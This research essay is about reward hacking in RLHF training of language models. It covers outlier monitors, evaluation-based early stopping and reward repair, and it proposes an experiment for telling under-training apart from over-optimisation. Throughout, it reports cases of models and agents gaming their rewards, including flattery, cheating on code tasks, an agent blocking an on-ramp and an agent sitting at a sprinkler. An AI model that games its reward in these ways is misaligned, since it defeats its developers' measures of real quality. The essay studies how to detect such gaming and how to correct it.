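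The measure also requires InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to exploits. A team can still train PPO against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did for their baseline runs. In another version, they added the Mahalanobis distance to the reward as a penalty. MOP stayed low, but this is weaker evidence of good behaviour because the policy was trained to keep the distance small.

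MOP can miss an exploit that the reference policy already uses frequently, because the exploit won't register as an outlier. It can also miss an exploit that InfoRM doesn't distinguish from quality, since such responses may look normal in InfoRM's representation. GPT-4's list of faults was short, so fluent, persuasive, wrong answers like those in Wen and colleagues' study might have passed as normal.

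### Stopping when an outside evaluation falls

A separate evaluation avoids some of these problems because PPO doesn't optimise it. Anthropic used a second reward model, trained on the other half of the data, for this purpose. A benchmark or a stronger judge can do the same.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple rule for when a decline should end a training job, aimed at companies that run many jobs on shared processors. Their program stops an RLHF job after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. It stopped 99.3% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of all the jobs it stopped, 98.3% were exploiting their reward.

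Zhang and colleagues got these figures entirely from simulated curves and trained no language models for the test. In the simulation, scores for 60% of RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while scores for the other 40% improved until the end, apart from noise. A rule that checks for declines should do well on such curves.

EvalStop's 1.5% false-positive rate also appears to include jobs that weren't RLHF. A cruder rule that stops every RLHF run at a fixed point has a published false-positive rate of 64.5%, but that rate would be 100% if it covered only healthy RLHF runs. Judging from the number of jobs, EvalStop wrongly stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs, which is still low.

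Real runs often level off, and the rule would behave quite differently on them. If quality is constant and the evaluation noise is independent each time, six evaluations have a 52% chance of including two declines in a row. Stopping a run that has truly levelled off does little harm. But a slowly improving run looks almost the same when the noise is larger than the improvement between evaluations, so the rule could easily stop training while the policy is still under-trained.

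More frequent evaluation catches real declines sooner. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with about 10% when evaluating every 15% and under 1% when evaluating every 30%. On real runs, more evaluations would also create more chances for a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that stops training when the loss levels off. It caught only 38% of the exploiting runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones. This result follows from their assumptions, because they gave both kinds of run the same loss curve, though it agrees with what Zheng and colleagues saw in real training.

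### Two runs with identical curves

Proxy reward and KL together can't show whether leftover reward exploitation comes from under-training or over-optimisation, however precisely a team measures them. Suppose the reference policy answers some prompt with a weak answer 90% of the time, a correct answer 5% and a flattering answer 5%. The reward model gives the weak answer 0 and each of the others 2. The true rewards are 0 for the weak answer, 2 for the correct one and −1 for the flattering one.

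Two PPO runs start from this policy. By chance, the first samples more correct answers early on and reinforces those, while the second does the same with flattery:

| | Weak | Correct | Flattering | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First run | 40% | 55% | 5% | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Second run | 40% | 5% | 55% | 1.20 | 0.99 | −0.45 |

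If the two answers swap roles in this way at every step, the runs have identical curves for proxy reward, KL and entropy throughout, even though one policy has improved and the other has become worse. The length curves are also identical if the two answers are equally long.

Labelling the flattery would distinguish these runs, but comparing scores would not predict what happens next. Correct and flattering answers earn the same reward, so PPO does not favour either.

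The following table lists common patterns with the explanations that each leaves open.

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward rising steeply, KL low | Under-training, or an exploit that needs little drift |
| Proxy reward rising, KL high | Over-optimisation, real improvement under a weak penalty, or harmless changes of wording |
| Proxy reward flat, KL falling | A policy shedding drift that earned nothing; exploits that pay may remain |
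| Both flat, learning rate near zero | Convergence, or under-training that the schedule has hidden |
| Both flat, learning rate still substantial | A balance between reward and penalty, scores too close together, or entropy near zero |
| Proxy reward falling, KL rising | Unstable optimisation, such as stale data or a failing value model |
| Length rising with reward, perplexity falling | Padding or collapse, or fuller answers from a more confident policy |
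| Exploits above the average penalised score for the same prompts | An exploit still spreading, while the true reward may be rising or falling |
| Exploits below that average | The removal claim, for as long as the gap lasts |
| MOP well above the reference policy's level | Exploitation, or good responses of an unfamiliar kind |
| Outside evaluation down twice in a row | Over-optimisation, unstable training, noise, or an evaluation that misses what improved |

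## A test that separates the two explanations

Most patterns in a training log fit more than one explanation, so a team that wants to know whether a run was too short has to train longer and measure what changes. The test proposed here combines parts from published work, but apparently nobody has run them together on a language model.

The team continues a finished PPO run to two and four times its original length, repeats the original run with a repaired reward, and measures the exploit share and the true reward in every case. The summarisation run of Huang and colleagues is a convenient example. It lasted 1,953 PPO steps, and its learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and fell linearly, presumably to zero.

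### Deciding what to count

The team should define the exploit before seeing any output from the new runs. "The summary ends in a question that the post doesn't ask" is a usable definition, but "the summary seems manipulative" leaves too much to each labeller's judgement. Choosing the exploit after seeing the output makes a false positive likely. If someone checks 20 unrelated habits that training doesn't affect, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the usual 5% level.

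Labellers then get one shuffled pool of responses from every checkpoint, without being told where each response came from. The pool should include responses from the reference policy, to show how much of the habit existed before PPO.

Blind labelling matters because labellers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly flag 5% of clean responses and catch 80% of real exploits. The share they report is then 5% plus three quarters of the true share, so reported shares of 12% and 8% mean true shares of about 9.3% and 4%. If these error rates stay the same throughout training, they shrink the measured change but can't reverse it. But if labellers know which responses come from later training and expect fewer exploits there, their errors can create a downward trend even when the true share hasn't changed.

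To measure the true reward, people compare each new policy's responses with the original policy's on the same prompts. A judge model can do this more cheaply, but it should not have labelled the reward model's training data or been trained on the same comparisons. The team should also test the judge on responses that contain the exploit, because a judge that rates closing questions as highly as the reward model does would show an improvement as they become more common.

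### Restarting a finished run

Comparing saved checkpoints from one long run takes less compute than training separate runs of different lengths, but the checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as training length. Halfway through a run planned for 3,906 steps, a linear schedule has reduced the learning rate to half its peak. A run planned for 1,953 steps has reached zero by the same step. The longer run's learning rate, summed over all steps so far, is 50% higher, and it hasn't yet had the very small updates that end the shorter run. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about cosine decay, where the planned endpoint affects every step.

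Learning-rate decay can change a model a good deal by itself. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes pretraining runs that kept the learning rate constant, then lowered it to zero in a short "cooldown". The loss fell sharply during the cooldown and matched that of a well-tuned cosine schedule. One explanation is that a high rate keeps the weights bouncing around good values, and the cooldown lets them settle. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a run in which the loss barely moved for more than 48,000 steps at the peak rate, which an observer mistook for a stall.

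Suppose a long PPO run has an exploit share of 15% at its midpoint and 10% at the end. The drop may come from the extra steps or from the falling learning rate. If the falling learning rate caused the whole drop, a run half as long with its own cooldown would also have ended at 10%. The evidence on cooldowns comes from pretraining loss, so it's unclear how much they affect an exploit share, but comparing the midpoint of one run with its end can't rule out such an effect.

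*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) avoids the problem by holding the learning rate constant throughout, which makes checkpoints within a run comparable. A run that has already decayed to zero needs a few more steps:

1. Load the final policy, the value model and the optimiser state, but keep the original reference policy. Measuring KL from the final checkpoint instead would reset the penalty and let the policy drift further.
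2. Raise the learning rate over about 50 steps to half its original peak, then hold it there.
3. Copy the policy at this point, and again at two and four times the original length. Train each copy for another 390 steps while lowering its learning rate to zero, and let the main run continue at the constant rate.
4. Measure the exploit share and the true reward of the three copies.
5. Repeat all this with several random seeds.

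The copy from just after the restart is the baseline. It has gone through the same rise and cooldown as the others, so differences between the copies come from the steps between the rise and the cooldown. A linear schedule that ends at zero has an average rate of half the peak, so each further 1,953 steps at that rate adds as much to the summed learning rate as the whole original run did.

The test is still possible if nobody saved the optimiser state, which consists mainly of running averages of past gradients that set the size of each update. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that resetting this state before a cooldown made pretraining results only slightly worse with the best cooldown shapes. Dropout should stay off. Huang and colleagues disable it because it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's probability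 ratios away from 1 before any update.

A constant learning rate also has risks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for PPO after a short warm-up, partly because developers can't know in advance how long a run should be. But in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a GRPO run with a constant rate peaked near step 200 and collapsed to almost no reward by step 280, while a cosine schedule avoided the collapse. If the proxy reward collapses in an extended run, the optimisation has failed, and the team should repeat the run at a lower learning rate before drawing any conclusion about training length.

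### Crossing length with the reward

Extending the run shows what more training steps do under the original reward. The team also needs runs with a repaired reward, at both the original and extended lengths, to find out whether the original reward causes the exploit.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, show how a repair can work. They keep the flawed reward and add a learned correction:

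$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

The method learns $g$ by comparing behaviour from a policy trained on the current reward with behaviour from a reference policy. If the flawed reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training loss keeps $g$ near zero for both. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss discourages raising the score of the better behaviour, so $g$ mostly lowers the score of the worse one. For summaries, $g$ would lower the score of the closing question and leave the other scores roughly unchanged.

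They tested the method on four simulated control tasks: managing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes in a grid world. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The policy learned to block an on-ramp, which kept traffic on the motorway fast by stopping other cars from joining it. Each round of repair used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, depending on the task.

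To save computing time, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used smaller batches and fewer PPO iterations than earlier work on the same tasks, so poor results could have come from short training instead of a flawed reward. They therefore checked that training on the flawed reward still consistently produced hacking, and that training on the true reward for the same time reached the best achievable result or came within one standard deviation of it. The second check showed that the shortened runs were long enough for the policy to learn good behaviour when the reward favoured it.

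| | Shortened runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Hacking in all four tasks | Hacking, in the earlier work |
| Repaired reward | Close to the best achievable result in traffic, pandemic and insulin | Traffic holds, pandemic improves, insulin gets worse |

Changing the reward fixed the behaviour without extra training, so under-training had not caused the hacking. The insulin result shows that a repair may hold only up to a certain length of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest retraining for about as many steps as the policies were trained for during the repair. The tasks are very different from language tasks, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so a repair based on human judgements could work less well.

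With a language model, the repaired runs should start from the reference policy, as the original run did. Starting from the final checkpoint would instead test whether PPO can remove an exploit the model has already learned. If repair removes the exploit at the original training length but extending the original run does not, length was not the cause. If only extension removes it, the removal claim gains support, provided that the repaired reward model scores the exploit lower on the same prompts. If each works alone, the team can choose the one that gives the higher true reward. If neither works, the model may have had the habit before PPO, and the reward may barely affect it.

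New comparisons might also improve the reward model in ways unrelated to the exploit. As a control, a team that can do another run could retrain the reward model on the same number of new comparisons that don't contain the exploit.

### More inner epochs and a weaker penalty

Two further runs test other meanings of "too little training". In the first, the team raises the inner epochs from four to eight on the same million responses. If this changes the exploit share as much as doubling the PPO steps does, extra updates matter more than fresh responses. If the proxy reward falls, the extra passes have probably made training unstable.

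In the other run, the team halves the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 and keeps the training length the same. A policy that has settled at the balance between reward and penalty won't change with more steps, but it will change with a lower coefficient. If the true reward rises, the penalty was holding it back. If the exploit share rises and the true reward falls, the penalty was limiting the damage.

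A weaker penalty may also change how quickly the policy learns. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares lowering the KL coefficient in stages with resetting the reference policy to the latest policy at each stage. Both methods have the same optimum if every stage converges. Lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed but not as well as resetting the reference, so how the policy approaches the optimum also seems to affect the result. If the proxy reward is still rising when the weaker-penalty run ends, that run also needs to be extended.

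### A fall from 12% to 8%

The numbers in this example are invented. Labellers find the exploit in 12% of 1,000 responses from the baseline copy and in 8% of 1,000 from the copy at twice the length. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

so the fall of 4 points is about three standard errors. Chance in which responses the team sampled would rarely produce it.

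But this calculation covers only one pair of checkpoints. Another run with the same settings and a different seed uses different prompts and samples, and may produce a different result. Huang and colleagues used four seeds for each model size, and only two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached the very high KLs where the summaries lost their spaces. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same supervised fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

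The rates of specific failures can vary more between seeds than overall quality does. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from reinforcement learning on code with three seeds. For the largest model, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of half a point or less, while two of the rates at which programs exceeded their resource limits had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points.

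If the true change varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and each measured change has a sampling error of $s$, the standard error of the average over $k$ seeds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{k}}$$

With $\tau = 3$ points and $s = 1.34$, one seed gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and the fall of 4 points is no longer remarkable. Labelling ten times as many responses reduces the standard error only to 3.0 points, while using five seeds reduces it to 1.5.

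Suppose the team runs five seeds, and the exploit share changes by −4, +2, −6, +1 and −3 points. The average change is −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6.2 to +2.2. The share fell in three seeds and rose in two, so the seed that looked convincing by itself isn't enough to show the direction of the effect.

Detecting a small effect can take many seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on supervised fine-tuning, estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. A test that extends existing runs should need fewer seeds, because the team compares each run with its own baseline. If the changes have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, eight seeds give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point fall.

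The seeds should come from separate original runs where possible. Restarting one checkpoint five times shows whether that policy needed more training, but gives little evidence about whether the recipe usually stops too early.

The team should also report every seed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raised their main comparison from three seeds to nine and found that results sometimes fell into two groups. They averaged the middle five seeds and discarded the two best and two worst. This is sensible for comparing methods, but in a study of exploitation, the two worst runs may be the ones in which the policy exploited the reward.

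### The decision rule

Before training starts, the team chooses the smallest changes it would act on, perhaps 2 percentage points in the exploit share and 2 in the win rate that stands in for the true reward. After the runs, it computes intervals across seeds for two slopes, one from the baseline training length to twice that length and the other from twice to four times the baseline.

- If the true reward rises and the exploit share falls, with both intervals clear of zero, too little training explains at least part of the leftover exploitation. The team should train for longer, as far as the true reward keeps rising.
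- If the true reward rises and the exploit share clearly holds steady or rises, the run was under-trained, but more steps won't remove the exploit. The team should repair the reward before settling on a length.
- If the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises, the run has entered over-optimisation. An earlier stopping point or a repaired reward is the better choice.
- If both intervals lie within 2 points of zero, the run has converged, and the repaired-reward and weaker-penalty runs show what to change.
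- If an interval is too wide for any of these, there is no verdict yet, and more seeds will help more than more labels.

The five invented seeds can't show which explanation is correct. The slopes can also differ between the two intervals. If true reward rises until the run is twice its original length and then falls, the result supports doubling the run but not quadrupling it.

### What could defeat the rule

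Some exploits appear only after the test has ended. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B cheated on about 3% of programming problems after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning, so an early check would have missed most of the cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a grid world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original study, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% after about a million PPO steps. Heath trained agents on learned approval signals for at most 3,072 steps, and the best of them never hacked. But it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, which Heath attributes to under-optimisation, so the absence of hacking doesn't show that it would behave well with more training.

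If a team finds no exploits in 1,000 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a rare exploit that scores well can become more common with further training. The result therefore applies only up to the longest run the team measured.

Training can also fail to find good behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training widened the gap between reward and safety because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they found safer ones. Prompts to explore and an entropy bonus didn't solve this. If an exploit persists after four times as much training, the team can write some good responses by hand and score them with the reward model. If these score higher than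 the exploit, the policy has failed to find them, and adding them to the supervised data may help more than further PPO steps.

One exploit can also replace another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this in the tomato task, where the flawed reward led the agent to sit at a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. With a reward learned from scratch, after 1,800 comparisons, the agent instead stayed at a single tomato, because it was rewarded for being there and not just for the first watering. Counting only visits to the sprinkler would have suggested that the exploitation had stopped. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that in story-writing models trained on a judge's scores, repetition rose from 11.5 to 13.6 on a standard measure and stray non-English tokens appeared in the stories. Labellers should therefore have a category for other suspicious habits, and someone should read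 the highest-scoring responses from every copy. If the exploit share falls while the true reward stays flat or falls, a new exploit may have replaced the old one.

Finally, the exploit share can fall on some groups of prompts while rising on others. Suppose that half the prompts in the invented example ask for advice and half ask for facts. The exploit share falls from 20% to 6% on advice and rises from 4% to 10% on facts. The overall share still falls from 12% to 8%, even though the rise on facts is 3.7 standard errors with 500 factual responses at each point. The team should use the same prompts throughout, choose the groups in advance and apply the rule to each group. Smaller groups have wider intervals, so a test can usually support only two or three groups.

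### Which runs to do first

The easiest step, which needs no training, is to label responses from the reference policy and the final checkpoint. If about the same share of responses show the exploit in both, PPO probably didn't create it.

The next step is to extend training to twice the original length, which tests the "too few epochs" claim directly and needs no new preference data. The step after that is to train with the repaired reward for the original length. With three seeds, these two experiments take about as much compute as nine original runs, including two extra original runs for the other seeds. The full design with five seeds, including the extension to four times the length under both rewards, takes the compute of about 55 original runs.

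With three seeds, the team can detect only large changes. If the spread is the same as before, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of the average. That is enough to distinguish a fall in the exploit share from 12% to almost nothing from no change, but not to confirm a fall to 8%. If the exploit share and the true reward both look flat, testing the weaker KL penalty is the best use of the next run. If the true reward is still rising, the team should first extend the same runs to four times the length.
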